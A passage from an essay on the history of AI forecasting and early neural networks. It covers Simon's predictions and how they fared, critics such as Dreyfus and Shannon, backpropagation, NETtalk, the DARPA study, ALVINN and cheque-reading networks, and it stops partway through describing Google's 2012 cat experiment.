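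The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems, but Newell and colleagues compared it with a very weak baseline, an exhaustive search that they estimated would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems the program proved in minutes. In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote an ordinary algorithm for the same kind of theorem. It proved all 52 in less than five minutes on an IBM 704, and most of that time was spent reading in the theorems and printing the proofs. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) objected that it was hardly fair to argue for heuristics "by choosing a particularly inefficient algorithm".

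Wang's method is simple enough to follow by hand. Theorem 2.45, for example, is "not (P or Q) implies not P". The method writes the first part to the left of an arrow and the second part to the right, then removes the logical words one at a time. It removes each "not" by moving its statement to the other side of the arrow, which leaves P on the left and "P or Q" on the right. It then splits the "or" on the right into its two halves, P and Q. P is now on both sides, so the statement is a theorem. The procedure always ends in either a proof or a counterexample. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes on this theorem, and Wang's program took about three seconds. The two programs ran on different computers, but hardware could not explain the gap between three seconds and the thousands of years that Newell and colleagues had estimated for an algorithm.

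Wang expected people to call the comparison unfair because the approaches were so different. Newell and colleagues also wanted a theory of how people solve problems, and a program that always succeeds is a poor model of a person. But Wang's result weakens an argument in Simon's talk. Simon had divided problems into well-structured ones, which people could already solve by known and feasible computations, and ill-structured ones, for which there was often no such method. The Logic Theorist was his best example of a computer starting to solve ill-structured problems. Less than a year later, Wang's algorithm provided a feasible computation for proving the same theorems, which made them well-structured by Simon's definition.

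Newell, Shaw and Simon later wrote the General Problem Solver, which was meant to separate problem-solving technique from any one subject. Newell and Simon described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December 1958, over a year after the talk. In *Artificial intelligence: an empirical science* (1995), Simon named means-ends analysis as its main principle. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new problem. For example, someone in Pittsburgh who has to attend a meeting in Chicago needs to reduce the distance. A train would do that, but it leaves from the station, so the next problem is how to get to the station.

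The method is general, but a person still has to describe each new subject to the program, including its possible situations, the differences that matter and the actions that reduce them. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*, described a program that Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT wrote on the same principles after studying how an investment officer at a trust company chose shares. In several tests it closely predicted the officer's choices, including the number of shares. But much of the achievement was Clarkson's, because he had first analysed the officer's steps himself.

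Newell, Shaw and Simon were also working on a chess program. Simon described computer chess in 1957 modestly, saying that several machines knew "the rudiments".

### Four predictions for 1967

The blog Conversable Economist reprints much of the talk, including Simon's evidence. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from A, a computer that designed small electric motors and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". He also mentioned the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois, which composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned that successful examples were "still very few". On this basis he predicted that four things would happen within ten years, by November 1967.

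**A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.** This did not happen by 1967. In 1964, Burck reported that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice, and that Simon still stood by his forecast. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, about thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon and Newell had hoped to make programs clever by imitating the selective way people search, but Deep Blue relied on examining about 200 million positions a second. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program regularly beat him, had told Burck that any champion chess program would win through its memory, accuracy and speed.

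**A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.** By 1967 no program had clearly done this. The Logic Theorist's shorter proof does not count, because Whitehead and Russell had already proved the theorem. A strong later candidate came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. But a person had posed the question, so the proof meets the prediction only if "discover" does not require the computer to come up with the theorem itself. If the proof does count, Simon was again about thirty years too early.

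**A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.** This prediction is hard to score because Simon did not say how many critics had to agree, or whether they could know that a computer had written the music. He told his audience that "a competent judge" already found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. The prediction was nearly true when he made it if one such judgement was enough, but by 1967 no computer-written music had come close to general acceptance among critics.

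**Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".** Gigerenzer and Goldstein provide good evidence that psychologists were much slower to adopt this approach. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the idea, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even at Carnegie, Simon could not persuade most of his younger colleagues to take part. The idea of thought as computation became widespread only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. The second half of the prediction was false in 1967, though it is loose enough that someone could call it fulfilled by the time the idea had spread.

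Simon judged his predictions far more generously. According to *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), he said in a 1994 interview that every prediction had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. This was itself a forecast, because no computer had yet beaten a world champion in a match. Four times the original ten years, counted from 1957, gives 1997, the year Deep Blue won. In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave him the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, and joked that some people never seem to learn (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

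His verdict is defensible only if the dates do not matter. Simon deserves credit for correctly predicting, when many people doubted it, that a computer would one day beat the best chess players. But he said "within ten years" in all four predictions. On an ordinary reading, three of them missed that deadline, and the fourth is too vague to count in his favor.

He also said in the talk that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Because "visible future" sets no date, the prediction cannot be marked as late. It shows how far he was willing to generalise from a handful of programs, each built for one kind of problem.

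### The twenty-year sentence

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". He wrote this in 1960, but people usually date it to 1965 because he reprinted it that year in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The twenty years therefore ended in 1980, or in 1985 if counted from the reprint.

Simon begins the paragraph with the principle that people and machines will divide work according to comparative advantage. The famous sentence follows, starting with "Technologically". The next starts with "Economically" and lists the jobs in which people will keep their greatest comparative advantage, including some manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

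In a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded from this context that Simon may not have been predicting human-level machine intelligence. If people would still have an advantage in so many jobs, perhaps the machines would not be able to do everything. Whether this reading is right depends on what "comparative advantage" means.

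A person can have a comparative advantage at a task even if a machine does it better. In another essay from 1960, which Langlois quotes, Simon imagined computers that were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at settling employees' grievances, with equal quality in both. Suppose a firm has ten executives, one such computer, and ten grievances to settle in the next hour. An executive can make one decision or settle one grievance in an hour, so the computer can make 100 decisions or settle ten grievances.

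| Division of work for one hour | Grievances settled | Investment decisions made |
|---|---|---|
| Computer settles grievances, executives invest | 10 | 10 |
| Executives settle grievances, computer invests | 10 | 100 |

The second arrangement is clearly better, although the computer is faster at both tasks. In an hour, the computer can settle ten grievances or make 100 investment decisions, so the firm gives up ten investment decisions for each grievance the computer settles. It gives up only one when an executive settles a grievance. The executives therefore have a comparative advantage at grievances, and the firm should leave grievances to them as long as computer time is scarce.

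This undermines Muehlhauser's reading. Simon's list of human jobs is compatible with machines that outperform people at every item on it, and he separated the technical claim from the economic one himself with the words "Technologically" and "Economically". He put the technical claim even more strongly in the other essay of 1960, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* There he predicted that the technical capability of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" would take "much less than twenty-five years" to acquire. He also wrote that it would be surprising if duplicating the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities took more than a decade. The twenty-year sentence should therefore be read plainly, as a forecast of machines that could do any human job. That forecast was false in 1980 and in 1985. No machine in either year could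 clean an unfamiliar house, teach a class of small children or run a department.

Muehlhauser is also right that people exaggerate the sentence when they quote it alone. It then sounds like a prediction of a world without jobs, but Simon expected people to go on working. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND paper, made the same distinction between what computers could do and what they would be used for. It predicted that as the technical problems were solved, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic consequences.

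Comparative advantage does not guarantee that the remaining jobs pay well. If the firm could rent more computer time at $50 an hour, the computer could settle grievances for $5 each, and the firm would have no reason to pay an executive more than $5 an hour to settle them. If computer time fell to $1 an hour, the limit would be ten cents an hour.

In *The Shape of Automation*, Simon gave a reason to expect wages to rise instead. The economics blog Digitopoly sets out his model, in which an economy makes a single good from labour and capital. Let *a* be the labour and *b* the capital needed to make one unit of the good, *w* the wage and *r* the interest rate. If competition keeps the price of a unit equal to its cost, then

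*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

If *a* = *b* = 0.5 and the interest rate is 10%, the wage is 0.90. If better machines then reduce the capital needed to 0.4, production becomes profitable, firms compete for workers, and the wage rises to 1.12, where costs equal the price again. Reducing the labour needed for each unit also raises the wage. Simon concluded that, as long as the interest rate stays constant, technical progress can only raise real wages. He allowed an exception for technology that needed so much extra capital that it pushed interest rates up sharply. Two economists published a more general version of the result in 2019, apparently without knowing about Simon's.

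Simon's algebra is sound, but it is least reassuring if machines can do all the work, as he predicted they would be able to within twenty years. In that case, one technique needs no labour, so *a* is zero. Whenever such a technique is profitable, firms can expand without hiring anyone, and their demand for capital drives up the interest rate, so the condition Simon relied on fails.

### What the 1960 essay got right

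The editors who commissioned *The Corporation* had asked Simon what management would look like in 1985. Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, reread the essay in 2002 and found that its predictions "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research. Simon expected machines to take over well-structured routine work. People would move into jobs that involved irregular or unexpected events, such as maintenance, the design of products and organisations, and personal services. He wrote that more people might also become salesmen. Langlois considers this an early and accurate description of the service economy.

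Simon reasoned that engineers can make a mechanism work in a complicated environment either by making it flexible enough to cope or by simplifying the environment. A locomotive, for example, needs a track to cross rough country that a person could walk across. Simplifying the surroundings is usually cheaper where a firm does the same thing many times, so machines spread fastest there. People remain where the orderly process meets the disorderly world. Simon also judged that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from replacing the brain's problem-solving abilities, and Langlois notes that machines were still far from matching human perception and movement more than forty years later.

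Langlois did not check the forecast against employment figures, but "remarkably well" is a fair judgement of the broad picture in retrospect. The success of the economic forecast does not support the technical one, however, because weak and very strong machines lead to the same division of work. People will go on settling grievances if computers are only ten times better at it, or if computers cannot do it at all, as was the case in 1985. Simon got the occupations right because his argument depended only on the order in which machines would be useful, and that order held even though he had greatly overestimated what they could do.

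### Bellman, Pierce and Shannon

Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming, objected well before 1967 in a letter to the journal that had published Simon's talk. He argued that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what these terms mean for a machine. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them. They wrote that they had given no special explanation of these words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

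The reply ruled out the excuse that they had been speaking loosely, but it also made the claim much harder to defend. In their paper of the same year on the Logic Theorist, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that the program had "only a few learning mechanisms" and did not form concepts. It stored the theorems it had proved and reused them. That is learning in a sense, but nobody would say that a person who could do only this had the human ability to learn, so Bellman was right to ask for a definition.

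The next public argument took place at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, opened a lecture by saying that he was no expert on computers and then described the limits of the existing programs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told him that his picture of the field was "almost completely false" because it was static. Marvin Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and that it would eventually read handwriting faster too. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He made no forecast of his own. He objected that a prediction without a date can never be shown to be wrong, which also applies to Simon's "visible future".

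Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more sympathetic to AI and gave more detailed reasons for caution. He accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it. But he added that a machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly, and that somebody first has to describe exactly what is to be imitated, which nobody could do for the brain. Computers were good at long calculations but poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. Shannon suspected that these abilities might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple function of its own.

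This is close to a description of a neural network, but Shannon did not expect quick results from those either. In 1963 he wrote that the simulated networks of the day had at most a few thousand nerve cells, compared with about ten billion in the brain, by his estimate. He expected nothing spectacular from such networks for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in brain science. He was more hopeful about the heuristic programs that Simon favoured. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But he also warned that predictions about technology are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate in a straight line when progress is exponential.

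Shannon's expectations for the following twenty years were much more accurate than Simon's. Shannon worked from facts that Simon also had, and asked what a computer would need for tasks that existing programs did not attempt. Muehlhauser believes he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the field for more than 40 hours at the time, and might have been swept up in the excitement if he had spent fewer than 15, though he admits this is a guess made with hindsight. He also points out that most early publications on AI contain no forecast, so the forecasts that survive may make the field look more optimistic than it was.

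### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. As the title suggests, he thought researchers had taken a few early successes as proof that they were on the way to a goal their methods could not reach. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls this mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple system work and assume that the same approach will lead to a practical, intelligent machine.

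The assumption fails when the difficulty of a task grows much faster than its size. Suppose that a program searching for a proof has ten possible moves at each step and can check 1,000 sequences a second. A three-step proof involves 1,000 sequences and takes a second. A ten-step proof involves ten billion and takes almost four months, and a fifteen-step proof takes more than 30,000 years. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A good heuristic slows this growth considerably but does not stop it. If it halves the number of moves worth considering at each step, the ten-step proof takes less than three hours, but the fifteen-step proof still takes almost a year, and each further step multiplies the time by five.

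Newell and colleagues had already reported that the time the Logic Theorist needed rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in a proof. The count of 38 theorems proved out of 52 does not show this increase, but the increase matters much more for a forecast because the interesting theorems of mathematics have long proofs.

A modest first success can lead to further progress, but there is no reason to assume that the remaining steps will resemble it without evidence of how the difficulty grows. Even specialists find this hard to judge. Wang's program used a different method and easily solved a problem that was supposed to grow explosively. The method worked because the logic in that chapter has a special structure. For logic in general, no procedure can always tell whether a statement is a theorem.

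Dreyfus also described what he thought the programs lacked. He argued that people do not solve problems mainly by searching through alternatives. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters and only then works through the possible moves. People understand an ambiguous sentence from its context without first listing its meanings. He concluded that a program built from explicit rules and search would do well in small, well-defined domains and fail outside them.

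Histories of the field disagree about Dreyfus. Pamela McCorduck's account gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was badly informed and deserved to be ignored. After reading Dreyfus's report, Muehlhauser changed his mind and found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He adds that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did. This is one reader's impression, and Muehlhauser says he did not have time to argue it in detail. But later events support his view, since by the mid-1970s many AI researchers had themselves concluded that their techniques worked only on simplified problems in restricted settings.

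Not all sceptics of AI had good reasons for their scepticism. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published an attack on AI that relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems of arithmetic. Muehlhauser was not persuaded, because Taube never explained why the theorem should stop a machine from being intelligent if it does not stop a brain. Dreyfus's report is still worth reading because he had looked at what the programs did and where they got stuck.

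Dreyfus overreached when he moved from existing programs to computers in general. In his 1965 report he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although elsewhere he made it clear that he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. Langlois describes his later position as the claim that computers will never be able to do what human brains can do. The evidence about symbolic programs does not support this broader claim. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess without anything like a master's sense of which part of the board matters, so success at that task did not require the human method.

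The broader claim also does not account for what a digital computer can do. As Shannon had said in 1961, it can carry out any procedure that someone can describe exactly, and the procedure does not have to consist of rules about the subject. Wang proved his theorems on an IBM 704, the same model that had run Rosenblatt's simulated perceptron, which learned to tell left from right without any such rule. Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt that explicit rules and search would produce general intelligence in twenty years, but those reasons did not apply to every program that a digital computer might run.

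## The return of neural networks, 1982 to 1995

Claude Shannon had expected simulated neural networks to do nothing spectacular for a decade or two, and he was about right. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a mathematical account of how a network could store information collectively, much as a physical system settles into a state of low energy. Many physicists followed him into the subject. A meeting on neural networks in 1985 had 60 participants, and an engineering conference in San Diego in 1987 had at least 1,500. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Bernard Widrow had worked on adaptive units at Stanford since 1960. When a speaker at a 1986 meeting credited him with a result from 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody in the room knew him.

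### Training a hidden layer

The technical change was a practical way to train more than one layer of weights. Such weights had never been hard to set by hand. Two hidden units are enough to compute exclusive-or, which a single unit cannot do. Both inputs connect to both hidden units with weights of 1. The first hidden unit has a threshold of 1, so it fires if either side of the card has a mark, and the second has a threshold of 2, so it fires only if both sides do. They connect to the output unit with weights of 1 and −1 respectively, and the output unit has a threshold of 1.

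| Marks on the card | "Either" unit | "Both" unit | Sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| One side only | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fires |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | Silent |

The perceptron rule cannot find these weights from examples, because the examples do not specify the correct output for hidden units. Sharp thresholds add to the difficulty, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the answer the same, making it impossible to tell whether the change was an improvement.

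Backpropagation solves both problems. It replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so that a unit with a weighted sum *E* sends out the signal

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*E*))

This rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a slope of *s*(1 − *s*), which is never more than 0.25. Training on one example then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the signals forward through the network, from the inputs to the output.
2. Multiply the error at the output (the desired signal minus the actual one) by the slope there. This gives the output unit's error signal.
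3. For each hidden unit, multiply that error signal by the weight of the connection to the output and by the hidden unit's own slope. If there are several output units, add up their contributions.
4. Change every weight by the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the signal that came along the connection, times a constant called the learning rate.

In a small example, an input of 1 feeds two hidden units, A and B, through weights of 0, and A and B feed the output unit through weights of 1 and −1. Both hidden units produce 0.5, so the output unit receives a sum of 0 and produces 0.5. If the desired output is 1, the error is 0.5 and the output unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Passing this signal back gives A an error signal of 0.125 × 1 × 0.25, or about 0.031, and B one of about −0.031. With a learning rate of 1, the weight into A rises by 0.031, the weight into B falls by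 the same amount, and both weights into the output unit rise by 0.0625. On the next pass, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Thousands of such small corrections can turn arbitrary hidden units into useful ones.

Several people worked out versions of this method independently, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It has no equivalent of the perceptron's convergence theorem, because the weights can settle at values that no small change improves, even when much better values exist. Minsky and Papert were unimpressed, and wrote in 1988 that there had been "little clear-cut change in the conceptual basis of the field". Only experiments could show whether the missing guarantee mattered in practice. The best known was NETtalk, whose output could be heard as speech.

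### NETtalk

English spelling mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network to turn letters into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It read seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. The output units stood for features of a sound, such as whether it is voiced, and the program picked the phoneme that best matched them.

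The researchers used two sets of training material, a transcript of a first-grade child's conversation and a pocket dictionary.

| Training material | Test material | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 words of the child's speech | The same words | 95% |
| 1,024 words of the child's speech | The next 439 words from the same child | 78% |
| 1,000 common words, no hidden units | The same words | 82% |
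| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same words | 98% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | Dictionary of 20,012 words | 77% |

The third and fourth rows show how much the hidden layer helped. A network without one, essentially a perceptron, already got 82% of the sounds right on the training words. Adding hidden units cut the error rate from 18% to 2%.

The network did much worse on new words. The 77% slightly overstates its accuracy on them, because the dictionary included the 1,000 training words. Leaving those out would lower the figure to about 76%, if all words counted equally. These are also percentages of sounds, not of whole words. If errors were random, a network that got 77% of sounds right would pronounce only about 27% of five-sound words without a mistake. Errors are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but a listener would notice a great many mistakes.

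Some of this weakness came from the small training set. According to a description of the data on ibiblio, Sejnowski later trained a network with an eleven-letter window on 18,000 words of the dictionary, and it got 92% of the sounds right in the remaining 2,000. That is good evidence of generalisation, although he did not publish the experiment, and some of the gain came from the wider window.

Most people encountered NETtalk by hearing it speak. Naomi Freundlich's 1989 article on "brain-style computers", reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, describes a lecture at Columbia University where Sejnowski played a tape of it. The tape began with garbled baby talk, which became ten distinct words after many repetitions. He told the audience that they had heard "a computer that taught itself to pronounce English text overnight", and they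 broke into applause. NETtalk also appeared on NBC's *Today* show.

The tape was genuine, but it suggested more than the experiment had shown. People had supplied the correct sound for every letter in the training text, so NETtalk did not teach itself in the ordinary sense. It babbled early in training because it had learned to tell vowels from consonants but gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. The words it was learning to say were a child's. The voice came from DECtalk, Digital Equipment Corporation's commercial speech synthesizer, which turned the network's phonemes into sound.

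DECtalk was also the obvious baseline for NETtalk. It looked up common and irregular words in a stored table of about a million bits and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg bypassed this part of the machine to play NETtalk's output. They did not publish a score for DECtalk on the same words, so their paper is no evidence that the network read better. It does show that a network of about 80,000 bits could learn from examples, in days, much of what specialists had written into rules by hand. They wrote that they were exploring basic principles, not aiming for perfect performance, and that NETtalk was too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read.

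### The DARPA study and the atom bomb

In October 1987 DARPA, which had mostly backed symbolic AI, began a five-month study of whether to fund neural networks on a large scale. The initial study cost $700,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor (1988). Widrow directed the study, and its panels heard about 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman gave them three questions to ask: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job.

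MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), the full technical report, is much more sober than its reputation. In his introduction Widrow wrote that hype and extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over good work, and that the field still had to show that networks could solve important problems in a superior way. The panels reviewed 77 applications and found that only four were in actual use:

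- a system that judged the risk of loans;
- a monitor for a factory making fluorescent lamps;
- a recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 spoken words;
- a device that stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines.

The telephone device, probably the most successful commercially, consisted of a single artificial neuron, and the factory monitor had only one layer. At least two of the four therefore did not depend on the new ability to train hidden units.

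The laboratory results mostly fell short of Widrow's standard. One network learned to tell sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. It classified 90% of 104 test patterns correctly, about as well as human operators and conventional programs. Another network matched the best conventional classifier of spoken vowels. Both results were respectable. In one place, the report made the kind of comparison that Widrow had complained about. It compared a program that recognised about 2,500 handwritten Japanese characters, with better than 92% accuracy, favourably with the average Japanese reader, who knows between 1,800 and 3,000. But a reader who misidentified about one character in twelve would have trouble reading a newspaper, and knowing characters is only part of reading.

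The most famous claim from this period is that neural networks were more important than the atom bomb. It comes from Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study. Olazaran traces it to a front-page report in the trade newspaper *EE Times* of his words at a San Diego conference in July 1988. Lupo was speaking of the technology "we are about to embark upon", so he was making a forecast and promoting a programme rather than reporting what existing machines could do. In his foreword to the study, he gave a milder opinion, marked as personal, that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing.

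The technical report recommended that DARPA re-examine neural networks, support research on how training scales up, and pay for better hardware. Existing simulators handled about ten million connections a second, while the panels estimated that a fly's nervous system handled a billion. They expected the gap to close within five or six years, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, put the figure at more than $400 million, and *EE Times* reported that Widrow had wanted five times as much.

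DARPA approved $33 million, to be spent over 17 months according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), or 28 months according to a later source cited by Olazaran. This was less than a tenth of the proposed total and, depending on the period, between about 30% and 50% of the proposed yearly rate. The newspaper item described the plan as developing a computer that could solve problems "the way the human brain does". The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* lists more modest work, including comparisons of neural networks with Bayesian classifiers, a standard statistical method, for speed, accuracy and cost, as well as work on theory and hardware.

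Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, openly called the programme a gamble. He said the hope was that large networks would do well on large problems, but that the theory was not good enough to support it. He was right about the theory, and large networks did eventually do well on large problems, but this took far longer than his programme allowed.

### Steering a van and reading cheques

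Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a network that steered a van using a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. The first version, which he reported in 1989, learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes and followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at about half a metre a second. Later versions learned from about five minutes of a person's driving. By the mid-1990s ALVINN had steered for 90 miles on a public highway at normal traffic speeds.

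The network learned from a person's driving, but a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the training examples didn't show how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau solved this by shifting and rotating each image, as though the van had strayed, and calculating the steering that would bring it back.

Pomerleau could not anticipate every such gap. On one drive in 1991, the van swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. He later worked out that the network had been using the roadside grass as its guide, and the bridge had none. The invented deer detector makes the same kind of error. A network trained on one type of road was also unreliable on another, so Pomerleau trained separate networks for different types. ALVINN did not plan routes or deal with junctions. It could keep to a road resembling the one it had learned on, so "drives a van" overstated its ability.

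Pomerleau moved to another method. In 1995 he and a colleague crossed the United States with a computer doing about 98% of the steering. The computer ran RALPH, a successor to ALVINN that was not a neural network, though people sometimes credit the journey to ALVINN.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories built convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, because a pen stroke looks the same wherever it falls. A network they described in 1989 had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, so it had far fewer values to learn from a limited number of examples. They trained it on 7,291 digits, mostly from envelopes handled by the US Postal Service. It misread 5% of 2,007 test digits. When they set aside the 12% with the least certain classifications, it misread 1% of the rest.

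The networks were useful to banks because they could reject an input instead of giving an answer. A machine that reads half the cheques and passes the rest to a clerk saves a lot of work if it makes very few mistakes on those it accepts. The banks' requirement was roughly that a system read half of all cheques, with no more than 1% wrong. In a test on 646 business cheques, the Bell Laboratories system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. Banks began using it in 1996, and within two years it was reading several million cheques a day.

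Few newspapers took much notice of the cheque-reading network. It only had to read amounts written on cheques, and its developers did not claim that it could generalise further. It came closer than any other neural network of the period to closing the gap between demonstration and use, largely because its task was narrow and a person backed it up.

### Why interest fell

Some researchers had foreseen a decline. Tomaso Poggio of MIT joked that every twenty years a virus infected brain scientists and made them uncritically enthusiastic about a new idea, with perceptrons in the 1960s and neural networks in the 1980s. He said in 1988 that there was a good chance neural networks would fall out of favor, as perceptrons had, once the hype disappeared.

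The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a theoretical objection. They argued that anyone who can think "Mary loves Paul" can also think "Paul loves Mary", because thoughts are built from parts that can change places. Symbolic programs have this property by design. A network that only learns associations might learn one sentence and not the other, so they concluded that it could at best be the machinery on which symbolic thought runs. Paul Smolensky replied that patterns of activity in a network can also have parts, though the parts vary with context. The debate was mainly about how to explain the human mind, and it probably reduced interest in neural networks less than the practical difficulties did.

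Computers were slow. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could train a network of 10,000 weights at about two letters a second on a VAX, a common research machine. At that rate, one pass through their dictionary would take 19 hours if its words averaged seven letters. LeCun's digit network took three days to train on a workstation. Labelled examples were also scarce, so there was a constant risk that networks would memorise them.

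Adding layers did not help as much as people had hoped, because the error signal faded on its way back through them. In the example of backpropagation above, it shrank to a quarter of its size after passing through one hidden layer. With connections of the same strength, it would shrink to about a millionth after ten layers, and the weights nearest the input would hardly change. Researchers analysed this "vanishing gradient" in the early 1990s but had no general remedy.

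Rival methods were often easier to use and at least as good. Speech recognition relied mainly on hidden Markov models, which estimate the probability of one sound following another. Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues, who worked in the same laboratories as LeCun, developed the support vector machine. It finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, the quantity *γ* in the perceptron theorem. Its calculation cannot get stuck at a poor solution, as backpropagation can. When LeCun's group published a comparison on handwritten digits in 1998, the best support vector machine misread 0.8% of them, which was also the lowest error rate of the group's convolutional network LeNet-5. A researcher with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer had little reason to choose a neural network.

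Most of these limits were temporary. The internet supplied vast numbers of examples. The decisive gain in computing power came from graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed to display pictures, rather than from the optical devices and special neural chips that the DARPA panels had looked to. Defense Media Network dates the change to 2009, when researchers ran algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s on powerful new processors. Smoother starting weights and units with a steeper slope eased the vanishing gradient problem. Once data and computing power were plentiful, neural networks also regained their advantage over rival methods, most visibly with the convolutional networks of 2012.

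Poggio's forecast was therefore right for about fifteen years and then wrong. Anyone who concluded in 1995 that neural networks had been tried and failed was judging networks whose size was limited by the computers of the day. But more data and faster chips did not remove every difficulty. The much larger networks in the 2018 wildlife-camera study still had trouble in new locations, as ALVINN had at the bridge.

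## Google's cat experiment of 2012

In June 2012 researchers from Google and Stanford University reported that a neural network trained on pictures from YouTube videos had developed a cat detector, although nobody had told it which pictures contained a cat. The project overcame two problems that had held networks back in the 1990s, slow computers and scarce labelled examples, by using a thousand machines and training without labels. Newspapers described a brain that had taught itself to recognise cats. The researchers had measured one unit in the network, which could sort cat faces from other pictures about ten percentage points more accurately than a program that always answers "no".

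### The network and its training pictures

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn to detect a kind of object from unlabelled pictures alone. Earlier attempts had mostly produced detectors for edges and blobs. The researchers suspected that this was partly because people had kept their networks and pictures small to save time, so they enlarged both. They took one colour frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels, when 32 by 32 was typical for such work. A standard face-detection program found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 small patches from these frames.

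The network had nine layers, made up of three copies of the same three-layer stage:

- In the filtering layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of the signals from one small patch, 18 by 18 pixels in size.
- In the pooling layer, each unit covers a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter units. It squares their signals, adds them and takes the square root, so its own signal changes little if a pattern shifts slightly.
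- The normalisation layer subtracts the local average and divides by the local variation, which makes differences in contrast matter less.

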